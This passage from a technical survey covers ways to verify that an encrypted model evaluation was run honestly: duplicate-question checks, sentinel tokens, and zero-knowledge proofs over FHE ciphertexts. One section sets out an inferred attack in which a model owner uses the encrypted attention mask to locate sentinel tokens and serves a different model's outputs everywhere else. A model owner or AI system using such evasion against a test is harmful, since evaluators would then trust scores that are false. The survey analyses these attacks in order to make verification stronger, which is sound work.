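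The evaluator can check for consistency without any known answers by sending some questions twice, under different keys, and comparing the answers. Suppose an owner uses a substitute model for a random quarter of the questions. Each repeated question then has a 37.5% chance of one copy going to each model. If the two models disagree on half of all questions, 20 repeats have about a 98% chance of exposing the difference. But the check doesn't catch an owner who uses the substitute for every question, or who chooses the model by content, for example by computing under encryption whether a question is longer than a certain length, because both copies then go to the same model. The evaluator also has to allow for small random differences under CKKS.

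A stronger variant gets certified answers from the owner after the owner can no longer change the encrypted ones. Chatel and colleagues note that any party that doesn't collude with the server can compute the check answers, and that anyone can do so once the server has committed to its results. They suggest using an ordinary proof to show that this party computed them correctly. For a model test, the steps could be as follows:

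1. The owner commits to the weights.
2. The evaluator sends real questions and plausible checks, each under a separate key.
3. The owner returns all the encrypted answers.
4. The evaluator reveals the checks, and the owner answers them unencrypted, with a proof that the committed model produced each answer.
5. The evaluator compares these answers with the encrypted ones.

The owner then needs proofs only for unencrypted runs on the checks, which take much less computation than proofs of the homomorphic operations. With 200 questions and 50 checks, an owner who alters 10 of the 250 answers at random has about a 90% chance of altering at least one check. If the owner alters only two, the chance falls to about 36%. The evaluator can't reuse the checks, and because they have to resemble the secret questions, the owner learns something about the test when they are revealed. The comparison must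 also use the converted model with its polynomial approximations, because otherwise errors from the approximations could be mistaken for cheating.

### Sentinel tokens in language models

In February 2026, Pal and colleagues proposed a version for language models. The user inserts a few extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the encrypted prompt. An attention mask, a table of ones and zeros that determines which tokens can influence which others, keeps the sentinels separate from the rest of the prompt, so the model produces the same logits for them as it would if they were sent alone. The user compares these logits with stored correct values.

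The server may behave arbitrarily, but the weights are public and a trusted party prepares the list. If the model were secret, someone with access to the weights would have to prepare the list, ideally with a proof that ties it to the owner's commitment.

The extra work is small, since three sentinels in a 128-token prompt add about 2% to the number of tokens. Pal and colleagues recommend accepting a total difference in logits of up to 15 or 20, because honest reruns differed so little in their unencrypted tests. Even the slightest compression they tried, which reduced the rank of the weight matrices from 2,048 to 2,047, produced a difference of at least 833.

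The first protocol has a known weakness when the server can skip individual token positions. A server that skips one token of a 100-token prompt has a 97% chance of avoiding all three sentinels. The second protocol therefore also adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the ordinary tokens. A small trained module, the noise predictor, tries to recover the pattern from the model's final internal values, and the user rejects the output if the predictor recovers the wrong pattern at any position. The predictor was right about 99% of the time. If its errors at different positions were independent, the user would reject an honest server's output on about 72% of 128-token prompts.

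Using secure computation split between two servers, the second protocol took 22.1 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system. This speed advantage doesn't carry over to FHE, where Pal and colleagues cite about 10 minutes for one pass through a model of 110 million parameters. The sentinels would still add little computation for an evaluator who already uses FHE.

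Pal and colleagues write that both protocols can detect a dishonest server under FHE, and argue that the server can't know where the sentinels are. That is the assumption that failed for replication, and the encrypted mask gives their positions away to anyone who can compute on it. In a standard mask, the first prompt token can use only itself, the second can use two tokens, and so on. If the owner counts the prompt tokens that a given token can use and the ones that can use it, then subtracts 1 so as not to count the token itself twice, the result is always N, the length of the original prompt. For a sentinel, the same calculation gives K, the number of sentinels. Writing s for the result, the owner can compute

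c = (N − s)/(N − K),

which is 1 for every sentinel and 0 for every other token. This takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so it is much easier than finding the checks in VERITAS. The owner can then return the real model's logits wherever c is 1 and another model's logits everywhere else.

A provider who wants to save money gains nothing by running two models, unless it uses the selector to copy out the sentinels and runs the real model only on those. A model owner who wants a better score can pay to run both.

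The noise in the second protocol doesn't clearly prevent this. In the version that Pal and colleagues tested, the predictor is a linear map from 2,048 internal values to 100 scores, so the internal values can change along at least 1,948 independent directions without affecting its output. An owner who knows the predictor could run the real model and shift the internal values along those directions, except at the sentinels, to favour a different answer. This attack on the two protocols is inferred from their design, and nobody appears to have implemented it. Sending the sentinels as separate prompts under separate keys would block the selector. But three random tokens look nothing like a test question, so the evaluator would have to replace them with full-length, plausible prompts.

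## Proving the operations on ciphertexts

The hidden checks failed because the owner could compute on them. A proof over ciphertexts shows that the owner carried out the agreed homomorphic operations. It doesn't have the same weakness because it keeps nothing secret from the owner.

The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. In 2023, proving a single multiplication of two ciphertexts took more than seven minutes. By November 2026, Cascudo and colleagues put the proving time for a small neural network, with 48 to 192 such multiplications, at a few minutes.

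### Why ordinary SNARKs fit FHE badly

Most SNARKs calculate in a prime field, the whole numbers modulo one large prime p, typically 254 bits long. The prover turns the computation into a list of constraints, each containing one multiplication in this field. The prover's work grows with the number of constraints.

FHE calculates with polynomials instead, and its modulus q is usually a product of several primes. In one setting that Cascudo and colleagues use, each polynomial has 8,192 coefficients and q is the product of three 45-bit primes, so a polynomial takes up 138 kilobytes. FHE software stores each coefficient as its three remainders modulo those primes, because the remainders fit into a processor's 64-bit numbers. It also uses the number theoretic transform (NTT) to convert polynomials into a form that can be multiplied position by position. Multiplying two converted polynomials takes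 8,192 small multiplications per prime, whereas the schoolbook method takes 67 million.

Multiplying two ciphertexts takes four polynomial products, or about 98,000 small multiplications, before any maintenance. Each small multiplication is modulo a 45-bit prime, but the SNARK calculates modulo p.

Maintenance operations fit even worse because they involve rounding, which can't be done on each remainder separately. For example, with the modulus 35 = 5·7, software would store 17 as (2, 3) and 22 as (2, 1). It can add or multiply the remainders modulo 5 without using the remainders modulo 7. But dividing by 7 and rounding down turns 17 into 2 and 22 into 3, although both numbers have the same remainder modulo 5. The rounded result depends on all the remainders, so separate proofs for each prime aren't enough.

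### Emulating one kind of arithmetic in the other

An owner can still use an ordinary SNARK by imitating FHE arithmetic inside the prime field. After each multiplication, the owner supplies a quotient and a remainder and proves that they are correct. Suppose the FHE modulus is 7, the SNARK's field is modulo 101, and the owner multiplies 5 by 6. The honest statement is

30 = 4·7 + 2,

so the result is 2. But the SNARK only checks the equation modulo 101, and a dishonest owner could claim that the result is 3 with the quotient 76, because 76·7 + 3 = 535, which is also 30 modulo 101. The product of two numbers below 7 is at most 36, so the real quotient is never more than 5, and a proof that the quotient lies in that range exposes the lie. The remainder needs a range check too, or the owner could leave it unreduced.

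These checks take far more work than the multiplication. The usual method is to write a number in binary and prove that b·(b − 1) = 0 for each bit b, which is true only when b is 0 or 1. A 60-bit range check therefore needs about 60 constraints, compared with one for the multiplication.

Viand and colleagues reduce the number of checks by postponing them. With a 254-bit field and a 60-bit FHE modulus, a product of four numbers has at most 240 bits and fits in the field, so they count four multiplications per reduction instead of one. If the 60-bit modulus is a product of two 30-bit primes, twice as many numbers fit and each reduction is half as wide. By their count, the overhead of the reductions falls by a factor of eight. The true saving is probably smaller, because multiplying four numbers takes only three multiplications and postponing a reduction makes its quotient longer.

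They tried this with BGV, which needs fewer non-arithmetic steps than the other schemes that support packing, and chose four proof systems. Groth16 proofs are fast to check, but the system needs a secret set-up, which the two sides can run together. Bulletproofs and Aurora need no secret set-up, and Aurora should also resist quantum computers. Rinocchio works directly on FHE's polynomials. For a long time, theirs was the only implementation available for comparison. In *Verifiable FHE via Lattice-based SNARKs*, Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues (2024) cite a time of 443 seconds for that implementation to prove one ciphertext multiplication. This excludes the maintenance steps that a deeper computation needs.

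### The sumcheck protocol

Newer designs rely on the sumcheck protocol, a method from 1990 that lets a verifier check the sum of a very long table without adding it up. Suppose the owner has a table with the four numbers 2, 5, 3 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. All the arithmetic is modulo 101. The polynomial

p(X, Y) = 2 + X + 3Y + XY

takes those four values when X and Y are each 0 or 1. The two sides then proceed as follows:

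1. The owner adds p(X, 0) and p(X, 1) and sends the result, g(X) = 7 + 3X. The evaluator checks that g(0) + g(1) = 7 + 10 = 17.
2. The evaluator draws a random value for X, say 4, and computes g(4) = 19. The owner now has to show that p(4, 0) + p(4, 1) = 19.
3. The owner sends h(Y) = p(4, Y) = 6 + 7Y. The evaluator checks that h(0) + h(1) = 6 + 13 = 19.
4. The evaluator draws a random value for Y, say 10, and computes h(10) = 76. It then only needs to check that p(4, 10) really is 76.

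If the owner had claimed 18, they would have needed a false first message, such as 8 + 2X. This agrees with the true 7 + 3X only at X = 1. At X = 4 it gives 16 instead of 19, so the owner has to send another false message in the next round. The final check then fails unless that round's random draw is a value where the false and true messages agree. Over both rounds, the chance that a false claim passes is at most 2 in 101.

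Sumcheck needs only 20 rounds for a table with a million entries. When proving a computation, the table holds products such as weights times inputs, so the prover sends polynomials of slightly higher degree. For a computation in layers, the GKR protocol starts from the outputs and uses sumcheck to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the inputs remains.

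The owner can avoid the back-and-forth by computing each "random" number as a hash of everything sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. But a dishonest owner can then try many false proofs in private until the hash gives a number that lets one pass. Each attempt must therefore have a tiny chance of success, and designers usually aim for about 1 in 2^128.

Random checks are less reliable in the ring FHE uses. In a prime field, a polynomial of degree one is zero at no more than one point. Modulo 15, however, 5X is zero at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, so an owner whose lie differed from the truth by 5X would go undetected a third of the time. The random values therefore have to come from an exceptional set, in which the difference between any two members has an inverse. The designer has to choose the FHE parameters so that a large enough set exists.

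Sumcheck by itself also reveals information. In the example, the evaluator learns from the first message that two of the hidden numbers add up to 7 and the other two to 10. If the table contained the owner's weights, the evaluator would learn something about them from every proof. Zero-knowledge versions mask the messages with random values.

### Commitments and range checks

The evaluator can't do the last check alone because it doesn't have the table. The owner therefore makes a polynomial commitment to the table before seeing any random values, and later proves the committed polynomial's value at (4, 10).

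The KZG commitments used for weights need a large prime field and a secret set-up. The recent FHE designs use commitments such as Brakedown and BaseFold, which need neither. The owner encodes the table as a longer codeword with an error-correcting code, so that any two different tables give codewords that differ in many places. The owner then puts the codeword into a Merkle tree and opens a few randomly chosen positions. Changing the table would mean changing so much of the codeword that the opened positions would almost certainly reveal the change.

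A range check can split a number into digits larger than bits. To prove that a number is below 10,000, for example, the owner can write 7837 as the digits 7, 8, 3 and 7, prove that they recombine to the number, and prove that each one appears in the table 0, 1, …, 9. A real proof uses larger digits and a larger table, and checks millions of digits together.

### Proving one homomorphic multiplication

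With these tools the owner can prove a full CKKS multiplication, including its maintenance. In the 2025 framework that Cascudo and colleagues extend, the owner supplies the results of the awkward steps as extra inputs and then proves that they are right:

1. The owner multiplies (A₁, B₁) by (A₂, B₂), which gives three polynomials. This takes only ring additions and multiplications, so sumcheck can handle it directly.
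2. For relinearisation, the owner splits the third polynomial, A₁A₂, into one piece per prime. They prove that the pieces recombine to A₁A₂, which is again ring arithmetic, and that every coefficient of each piece is smaller than its prime. They then multiply the pieces by the evaluation key and add the results to the other two polynomials.
3. For rescaling, the owner supplies a quotient and a remainder for the division by one of the primes. They prove that quotient times prime plus remainder gives the original, and that both are in range.

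The range check in the third step is essential because, without a limit on the remainder, the owner could return any quotient. For example, 7837 divided by 100 is 78 with remainder 37, but 77·100 + 137 is also 7837, so the owner could return 77 instead.

The owner commits to all the pieces, quotients and remainders before the random values are fixed. Sumcheck then reduces all the equations to claims about the committed polynomials at a few random points, and the owner opens the commitments at those points.

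### From Rinocchio to one proof per prime

The first designs that worked directly on polynomials left out maintenance operations. One line of work compressed ciphertexts with hash functions that preserve addition and multiplication but not relinearisation or rescaling, so the ciphertexts kept growing. Atapoor and colleagues' analysis of a design by Bois and others found that ciphertext size grows with 2^(2d) after d successive multiplications, a factor of about 1,000 after five.

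Rinocchio, by Ganesh, Nitulescu and Soria-Vazquez, adapted an efficient SNARK from fields to rings. It can prove an addition or multiplication of polynomials without emulation, but it has no native way to prove rounding or a switch from one ring to another. An owner using it would have to skip the maintenance operations. The modulus and the number of polynomials per ciphertext would then grow exponentially with depth, which rules out Rinocchio for anything like a modern neural network.

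Atapoor and colleagues instead worked over finite fields. They divided the computation by prime and by layer, cutting it wherever relinearisation or rescaling mixes the remainders. Each block contains arithmetic modulo one small prime and gets its own proof. Common SNARKs need primes of around 256 bits to be secure, but FHE's primes often have about 30 bits. The team therefore used lattice-based SNARKs, which remain secure over small fields.

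The test network had 5 to 100 encrypted inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. It used squaring as its nonlinear function and included one round of maintenance. Six proofs, with a total of 3.1 million constraints, covered the whole computation. The owner needed 116 to 167 seconds to produce them, and checking took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. The proofs took up only 187 kilobytes, but the public parameters took up 11.6 gigabytes, and set-up took 30 to 41 minutes.

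This was the first implementation to prove several ciphertext multiplications in a row, but it doesn't suit a test of a secret model. Atapoor and colleagues removed the parts of the SNARK that provide zero knowledge, and adding them back would not be enough because the verifier needs the intermediate ciphertexts between blocks to check each proof. An evaluator with the secret key could decrypt these to get the values inside the network, which would make the weights much easier to work out. The checks also use a secret verification key, so outsiders can't repeat them.

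### Proving a bootstrapping operation

Neither of these experiments included bootstrapping. In 2024 Louis Tremblay Thibault and Michael Walter proved that bootstrapping was carried out correctly in TFHE, where each bootstrapping also applies a look-up table.

Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* reports that a direct approach ran out of memory on a cloud computer with 128 gigabytes, even with moderate toy parameters. The researchers then took advantage of the structure of TFHE's bootstrapping, which is mainly a loop of 600 to 700 nearly identical steps. For each step, the owner produces a proof that the step is correct and that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole loop. This technique, called incrementally verifiable computation, needs so little memory that an ordinary laptop can run the prover.

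The researchers also changed the FHE scheme to suit the proof. They replaced TFHE's usual modulus with the prime that their proof system, plonky2, uses, and rebuilt the key switch from operations that the proof already covered. They then adjusted the other parameters to keep 128-bit security.

*Proving Correct Execution of TFHE's Bootstrapping using plonky2* (Tremblay Thibault, 2025) reports that proving the bootstrapping took just under 20 minutes on a large cloud machine. The proof is about 200 kilobytes and takes less than 10 milliseconds to check. Two general-purpose proof systems, which can prove the execution of any ordinary program, were at least 100 times slower.

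Those 20 minutes cover one bootstrapping of one small encrypted value. A TFHE network typically bootstraps once for every neuron that applies a nonlinear function, so proving 1,000 neurons would take about two weeks on the same machine. The verification time is more encouraging, since the evaluator would need only ten seconds to check all 1,000 proofs.

Much of the work goes into imitating polynomial arithmetic with field elements. *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2026) avoids this with constraints that apply directly to rings. It also replaces the repeated checking of earlier proofs with folding, which merges the claims about successive steps into a single claim that the owner proves at the end.

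### A version of CKKS made for proofs

The 2025 framework adapted CKKS itself so that proofs could follow its arithmetic more easily. It makes two changes.

Ordinary CKKS removes one prime from the modulus at each rescaling, which moves the ciphertext to a different ring. The proof-friendly version keeps the ciphertext in the original ring and sets its remainders for the removed primes to zero. A single proof can then cover ciphertexts from every stage of the computation.

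The other change provides a large exceptional set. Standard CKKS chooses primes for which the ring splits into fields the size of the primes, about 2^45 elements in the example above, which is too few to draw safe random values from. The proof-friendly version chooses primes for which the ring splits into fewer, larger fields, with at least about 2^128 elements each. The NTT then has to stop a step or two early, which slows the encrypted computation by about 20%.

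The encrypted computation remained practical, but the proofs did not scale. The researchers measured two of the building blocks and estimated that proving each ciphertext multiplication would take 25 seconds on 48 processor threads.

Three parts of the proof caused the difficulty. The openings of the polynomial commitments were hundreds of kilobytes even for very small parameters, and grew with the square root of the number of operations. The framework also had no efficient way to prove that the operations were connected in the agreed order. Range checks were the worst, because the owner had to give each of the 8,192 coefficients in a polynomial its own ring element. To check 1,024 polynomials, the owner had to commit to at least four lists of about 8.4 million ring elements each. At 138 kilobytes per element, storing one list in full would take more than a terabyte.

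### Packing removes the largest overhead

In *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, Cascudo and colleagues address each of these problems with a separate technique. Packing lets the owner commit to the compact polynomials and still prove statements about their individual coefficients. Here, the term does not refer to putting many questions into one ciphertext.

An example with two coefficients per ring element shows why this works. Suppose the owner has committed to the elements 3 + 5Y and 4 + 7Y. Written out, the coefficients form the table 3, 5, 4, 7, which corresponds to the polynomial

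u(X, Z) = 3 + X + 2Z + XZ,

where X selects the element and Z selects the coefficient. At the end of a sumcheck, the evaluator might need u(10, 4), which is 3 + 10 + 8 + 40 = 61. The owner has made no commitment to u. They have committed to the shorter list, whose value at X = 10 is

(3 + 10) + (5 + 2·10)·Y = 13 + 25Y.

The evaluator can then compute u(10, 4) itself from the two coefficients: (1 − 4)·13 + 4·25 = 61. A single opening of the compact commitment thus replaces a commitment to the full table. With 8,192 coefficients, the calculation is longer but still small.

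For the range checks, the owner also has to commit to the digits of each coefficient. The digits are small, so they don't each need a whole ring element. The owner represents them in a much smaller ring or an ordinary prime field, and uses the packing technique to prove that they are the digits of the coefficients in the ciphertexts.

### BatchFold and SparsePack

BatchFold makes the commitments smaller. A commitment to polynomials over CKKS's ring splits into commitments over the smaller fields. With 8,192 coefficients, there are 2,048 fields for each prime, so opening each commitment separately would repeat nearly the same work 2,048 times.

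BatchFold combines the claims instead. Suppose the owner claims that f₁(z) = 5 and f₂(z) = 8. The evaluator draws a random number, say 3, and the owner proves only that f₁ + 3f₂ equals 5 + 3·8 = 29 at z. If either claim is false, the combined claim is also false for all but at most one choice of the random number.

Opening proofs were up to 9.5 times smaller and 2.8 times faster to produce this way than when BaseFold commitments were opened one by one. An opening for 65,536 ring elements took 57.7 seconds on one thread. Cascudo and colleagues calculate that this is 302 times as fast as the original implementation in the 2025 framework, although the framework's paper also describes an improved version without giving its proving time.

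SparsePack deals with the wiring, which specifies which results feed into which operations. Without this part of the proof, the owner could skip a layer or add a hidden filter.

The natural way to describe the wiring for a sumcheck is a table with an entry for every combination of one output and two inputs, set to 1 if the connection exists and 0 if it doesn't. For one of the test networks, the table has 2^34 entries (about 17 billion), of which at most 32,768 are nonzero. SparsePack stores only the positions and values of the nonzero entries and packs them into a short list of ring elements. Both sides know the wiring in advance, so the owner can commit to this list once per architecture and reuse the commitment for every proof.

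For the largest test network, SparsePack produces 163 megabytes of proof, while Spark, an earlier method for such sparse tables, would produce about 6.5 gigabytes. The researchers estimate that SparsePack is also 10 to 23 times as fast as Spark.

### What the network experiments measured

Each of the three test networks takes 30 numbers as input, passes them through two hidden layers, and returns two outputs. Each hidden neuron squares its value, which takes one ciphertext multiplication. The networks are large enough for simple classification tasks, such as using 30 measurements to decide whether a breast tumour is malignant. Cascudo and colleagues did not study how accurate the networks would be.

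| Hidden neurons (= ciphertext multiplications) | Range proof, measured | Layer-by-layer arithmetic, estimated | Size of wiring proof, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 min 24 s | 3.0 s | 159 MB |
| 80 | 2 min 47 s | 5.9 s | 159 MB |
| 192 | 5 min 54 s | 21.9 s | 163 MB |

All times are for one processor thread. The researchers ran the range proofs from start to finish. They estimated the times for the other parts by counting the operations that each network needs and multiplying by the measured times of the building blocks. The estimate for the wiring proof is about 14 seconds for each of the two smaller networks. Nobody has reported timing a complete proof for one of these networks in a single run, but the range proofs account for most of the total, so the other estimates would have to be far off to change it much.

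The 2025 framework would have needed at least 80 minutes on 48 threads for the largest network, at 25 seconds per multiplication. This time is an estimate because the framework would probably have run out of memory.

The number of weights affects the time less than one might expect. The smallest network has about 1,500 weights, but multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted weight doesn't require relinearisation, and the new design can add these products without rescaling each one. The number of slow range checks therefore depends on the 48 squarings.

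One proof also covers many questions. Each ciphertext holds the same input for 4,096 questions, so an evaluator with 200 questions could send them together and check a single proof. The evaluator would receive at least 159 megabytes, about twenty times the size of the encrypted questions.

The evaluator can't yet say how long checking would take, because Cascudo and colleagues have not measured full verification. On one thread, the vfhe software library takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for a BatchFold opening and 1.8 seconds for the largest range proof, but they warn that it is hard to extrapolate from these parts. In theory, verification time grows much more slowly than the computation, because the evaluator can process the wiring once and reuse the result.

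A more serious gap for a model test is that the proofs do not yet hide the model. Cascudo and colleagues leave this to future work but expect standard methods to suffice: a zero-knowledge sumcheck, commitments with zero-knowledge openings, and noise flooding or a newer form of circuit privacy for the returned ciphertexts. They do not estimate how much time these would add. Until someone builds that version, each proof an owner produces with the published system could reveal information about the model's weights.

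The new design lets the prover supply unencrypted inputs, such as the weights, through a committed polynomial. The owner needs this to tie each answer to the commitment made before the test. Keeping the weights within the agreed range would require another check, and the existing range proof looks suitable.

The networks are also shallow, with two successive squarings, so they need no bootstrapping. Cascudo and colleagues do not report a proof of CKKS bootstrapping. A deeper model would need either such a proof or a much larger modulus, which would make every ciphertext and proof larger.

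### Proving only the matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) therefore gives proofs only for matrix multiplication, not for general computations. A SNARG is like a SNARK, but its proof shows only that a statement is true, not that the prover knows any hidden values.

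Their design turns polynomials into single field elements. Suppose the owner multiplies 1 + 2Y by 3 + Y in a ring where Y² counts as −1. The ordinary product is 3 + 7Y + 2Y², so the result in the ring is 1 + 7Y. The owner can express this without the special rule for Y² as

(1 + 2Y)(3 + Y) = (1 + 7Y) + 2·(Y² + 1).

If this equation is correct, it holds for every value of Y. At Y = 10, for example, the left side is 21·13 = 273 and the right side is 71 + 2·101 = 273. A false equation would fail at almost every point. The owner can therefore replace each polynomial with its value at one random point and use an ordinary field-based sumcheck for the rest.

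According to Tremblay Thibault and colleagues' conference poster, the proofs are 183 to 250 kilobytes and hardly grow with the size of the matrix. Producing them took from about half a second to 102 seconds, and the polynomial commitment accounted for more than half of that time. Anyone can check the proofs without the secret key. The parameters provide about 100 bits of security, less than the usual 128.

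The researchers judge practicality by whether the client saves work. Once the two parameters that describe the size of the matrix product exceed 2^7 and 2^8, the client spends less time encrypting the vector, checking the proof and decrypting the result than it would spend doing the multiplication itself.

That criterion assumes that the client has the matrix, which it does in this design because the matrix is public and only the vector is private. An evaluator could use the system to test an open-weight model on secret questions, at least for one linear layer. If the model were secret, its owner would have to hide the matrix and prove knowledge of weights that match the commitment, which requires a zero-knowledge SNARK instead of a SNARG. The nonlinear functions between the matrix products would also need proofs, unless the evaluator decrypted the values after each layer and computed the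 functions itself. The evaluator would then see the network's intermediate values, much as with the intermediate ciphertexts in Atapoor and colleagues' design.

### Faster proofs for exact schemes

*Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster proof generation for BGV and BFV. For a computation with 16 layers and about a million operations on the hidden values, one processor core produced a 30-megabyte proof in 6 to 12 minutes. An earlier system, Phalanx, took 2.27 hours and produced a 61.4-megabyte proof. When the computation applies the same operations to 16 values at a time, Lasagne's time falls to four to five minutes. The researchers also applied it to encrypted face recognition.

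These times can't be compared directly with those for the CKKS networks. Lasagne's million operations are additions and multiplications of the hidden numbers, while each of the 192 multiplications in the largest CKKS network acts on whole ciphertexts, which hold 4,096 numbers apiece.

Blind Fractal, one of the systems Lasagne is compared with, computes the proof itself under encryption. So do the methods in *Blind zkSNARKs for Private Proof Delegation and Verifiable Computation over Encrypted Data* (Gama, Heydari Beni and colleagues, 2024) and *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025). These proofs are about the hidden numbers, so the owner doesn't have to prove relinearisation or rescaling.

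## Proving the result under the encryption

A proof under encryption covers only the computation on the plaintext. When the model owner squares an encrypted 8, for example, it has to cover only 8² = 64, whereas a proof over ciphertexts has to cover four products of large polynomials, a relinearisation and a rescaling. The owner can't read the plaintext, so they run the prover homomorphically too, and the evaluator decrypts the answer and the proof together.

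### Proving something about numbers the owner can't read

Suppose the one-layer model gets a second step that squares its output, and the evaluator sends the questions (5, 3) and (1, 0). The first step gives 8 and 3, and the squares are 64 and 9. To prove the squares, the owner draws a straight line through each pair of values, working modulo 101:

h(X) = 8 − 5X and y(X) = 64 − 55X.

At X = 0 the lines give the values for the first question, and at X = 1 those for the second. If both squares are correct, h(X)² − y(X) is zero at both points, so it must be a multiple of X(X − 1). Here

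h(X)² − y(X) = 25·X(X − 1).

The owner commits to both lines and to the factor 25. The evaluator then picks a random point, say 10, and learns that h(10) = 59 and y(10) = 19. It checks that 59² − 19 equals 25·90 modulo 101, and both are 28. If the owner had returned 65 instead of 64, the check would pass at no more than one of the 99 points other than 0 and 1, whatever factor they had committed to.

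The owner can do all of this on ciphertexts. The value h(10) is 10·3 − 9·8, so the owner multiplies two encrypted values by known numbers and adds the results. The factor 25 is (3 − 8)², which takes one ciphertext multiplication.

The commitments look like a harder problem, because they rely on hash functions, and hashing the hidden numbers under FHE would take a huge number of bit operations. The owner avoids this by hashing the ciphertexts, which are ordinary data to them. The whole procedure is then:

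1. The owner runs the model on the encrypted questions and keeps the encrypted intermediate values.
2. Still under encryption, they encode these values with an error-correcting code.
3. They put the resulting ciphertexts into a Merkle tree and hash its root to get the random numbers.
4. They use these numbers to compute the rest of the proof under encryption.
5. The evaluator checks the hashes, decrypts the few ciphertexts that the owner has opened, and checks the equations on ordinary numbers.

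The owner still relinearises, rescales and bootstraps, but these operations leave the hidden numbers unchanged, so they don't appear in the equations. If the owner makes a mistake in one of them, the 64 decrypts to something else and the check fails. The drawback is that the prover must do every addition and multiplication homomorphically.

### Making a proof system fit inside FHE

Two teams developed this approach at about the same time. Both built on FRI, a method for showing that a committed list of values comes from a polynomial of limited degree. The owner repeatedly halves the list by using a random number to combine pairs of values. A list from such a polynomial shrinks to a constant, and any other list almost certainly doesn't. Halving only requires multiplying by known numbers, which is fast under FHE.

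*How to Prove Statements Obliviously?*, by Garg, Goel and Wang, develops the theory without an implementation. For a computation with |C| operations, the owner needs on the order of |C|·log|C| extra homomorphic operations, which add only a constant number of successive multiplications. The proof's size and checking time grow with log²|C|. Ignoring constant factors, for a million operations the owner would perform about 20 million extra ones and the evaluator would perform 400 steps. The evaluator must also preprocess the computation once, but can reuse the result for every question.

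Proof systems need a very large field to be sound, but FHE works best when the encrypted numbers are small. *HELIOPOLIS* (Aranha, Costache and colleagues, 2024) therefore spreads each large number over several ciphertexts. With 16 ciphertexts, each working modulo 65,537, the field has about 2^256 elements.

Depth, the number of successive multiplications, was another obstacle. For a polynomial with 131,072 coefficients, the usual method needs a depth of 18 to encode the list and 17 to halve it repeatedly. Multiplying by a known number also adds noise, so the usual method would require a ciphertext modulus of at least 700 bits. Aranha and colleagues cut the depth to two for encoding and one for halving, but their method uses more multiplications in total.

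The halving phase of FRI took 5.4 seconds on 32 threads for 4,096 encrypted lists at once, each from a polynomial with up to 2,048 coefficients. Checking took 12.3 milliseconds. According to Aranha and colleagues' slides, settings that favour the evaluator cut checking to 5.6 milliseconds but raise the owner's time to as much as 79 seconds. The International Association for Cryptologic Research reproduced the results. They cover only FRI, not running a model or producing the rest of the proof.

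### A complete proof system, counted but not run

Gama and colleagues designed a blind version of a whole proof system, Fractal, which checks multiplications much as in the example with the two lines. They used GBFV, a variant of BFV that can directly encrypt elements of a field with about 2^128 members. But each GBFV ciphertext holds only 96 of these elements, while ordinary BFV with the same ring would hold 6,144 numbers.

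For a computation with about a million constraints, they estimated that the proof would take 29 hours on one core, or 18 minutes on a 96-core server if the work divides perfectly. They got these figures by counting operations and multiplying by the time each takes in a ring of similar size. Zhang and colleagues, who compared this system with their own, Lasagne, give 9.26 hours for the earlier system on a computation of about the same size.

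The proof needs 10.6 million rotations at 9 milliseconds each, which account for about nine-tenths of the total time. Nearly all of the rotations come from encoding lists and converting them back.

If the weights are secret, each product of a weight and a hidden value needs its own constraint. A million constraints would therefore cover one answer from a network with roughly a million weights. The CKKS networks of Cascudo and colleagues have far fewer weights, although one of their proofs covers 4,096 questions.

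### Laminate

Laminate, by Peshawaria and colleagues, works with BGV and BFV and avoids most of the encoding. It uses the GKR protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer. The owner computes each protocol message under encryption and doesn't have to commit to the values between layers.

Laminate also keeps the values packed, so each homomorphic operation acts on all the slots at once, both when the owner runs the model and when they compute the proof. Many earlier schemes of this kind can't prove computations on packed values, so an owner using them would lose the main source of speed in FHE. Laminate's proof adds only a constant number of successive multiplications, however deep the model is.

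In October 2026 the team replaced its earlier estimates with measurements from a C++ implementation. The test computations had 2^34 (about 17 billion) operations on hidden numbers. They were not language models, but a language model with eight billion weights performs roughly that many operations per token.

| Version | Overhead for the server, relative to plain FHE | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|
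| Smaller proofs | 21 to 33 times | 52 to 54 MB |
| Faster proving | 10 to 14 times | larger |

If a test took one hour under plain FHE, proving the computation would add roughly a day with the smaller proofs, or about half a day with the faster version.

For each request, the client does much less work than running the computation itself would take. The team considers this the main advance over earlier work, in which a client who could run the computation often had little reason to delegate it. An evaluator who lacks the weights could never run the computation itself, but fast checking still helps if several parties want to repeat the check.

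To keep proofs small, the design has the owner pack the protocol's messages into a few ciphertexts. In May 2026 the team published an attack that lets a dishonest owner exploit this step. The corrected version adds a random test that the packing is well formed, which requires one more ciphertext for each bit of security.

### Keeping the weights private

Aranha and colleagues explicitly cover a server with a private model. The model's owner enters the weights unencrypted, which speeds up the encrypted run. In Gama and colleagues' measurements, multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number was about 70 times as fast as multiplying two ciphertexts.

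The proof must then be zero-knowledge, and the encryption can undermine that. The evaluator sees the noise in every ciphertext it decrypts, so the owner needs circuit privacy for the ciphertexts in the proof as well as for the answer. Packing also leaks information, because a ciphertext can hold 4,096 or more values and the evaluator needs only two for each check. Aranha and colleagues move those two values into a smaller ciphertext, while Gama and colleagues can also multiply the unwanted slots by zero.

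The soundness definition in HELIOPOLIS has the gap described earlier, since it requires only that some set of weights produces the answer. The owner could close this gap by putting the weights in a separate list, publishing the root of the list's Merkle tree before the test, and using that root in every proof. Each proof would open a few positions in the list, so the owner would have to add enough randomness to keep the weights hidden across all the proofs in the test. This would extend the published design, and the overhead is unknown.

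### Fherret's third route

Huth and colleagues designed Fherret to protect the owner's privacy. It uses "MPC in the head" (MPC is secure multi-party computation). The owner simulates several participants, each holding a random-looking share of the secret function, and then lets the evaluator inspect some of them.

A simple version with two shares shows the idea. The owner splits the weights (2, −1) and bias 1 into two sets:

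- weights (7, 4) and bias −3
- weights (−5, −5) and bias 4

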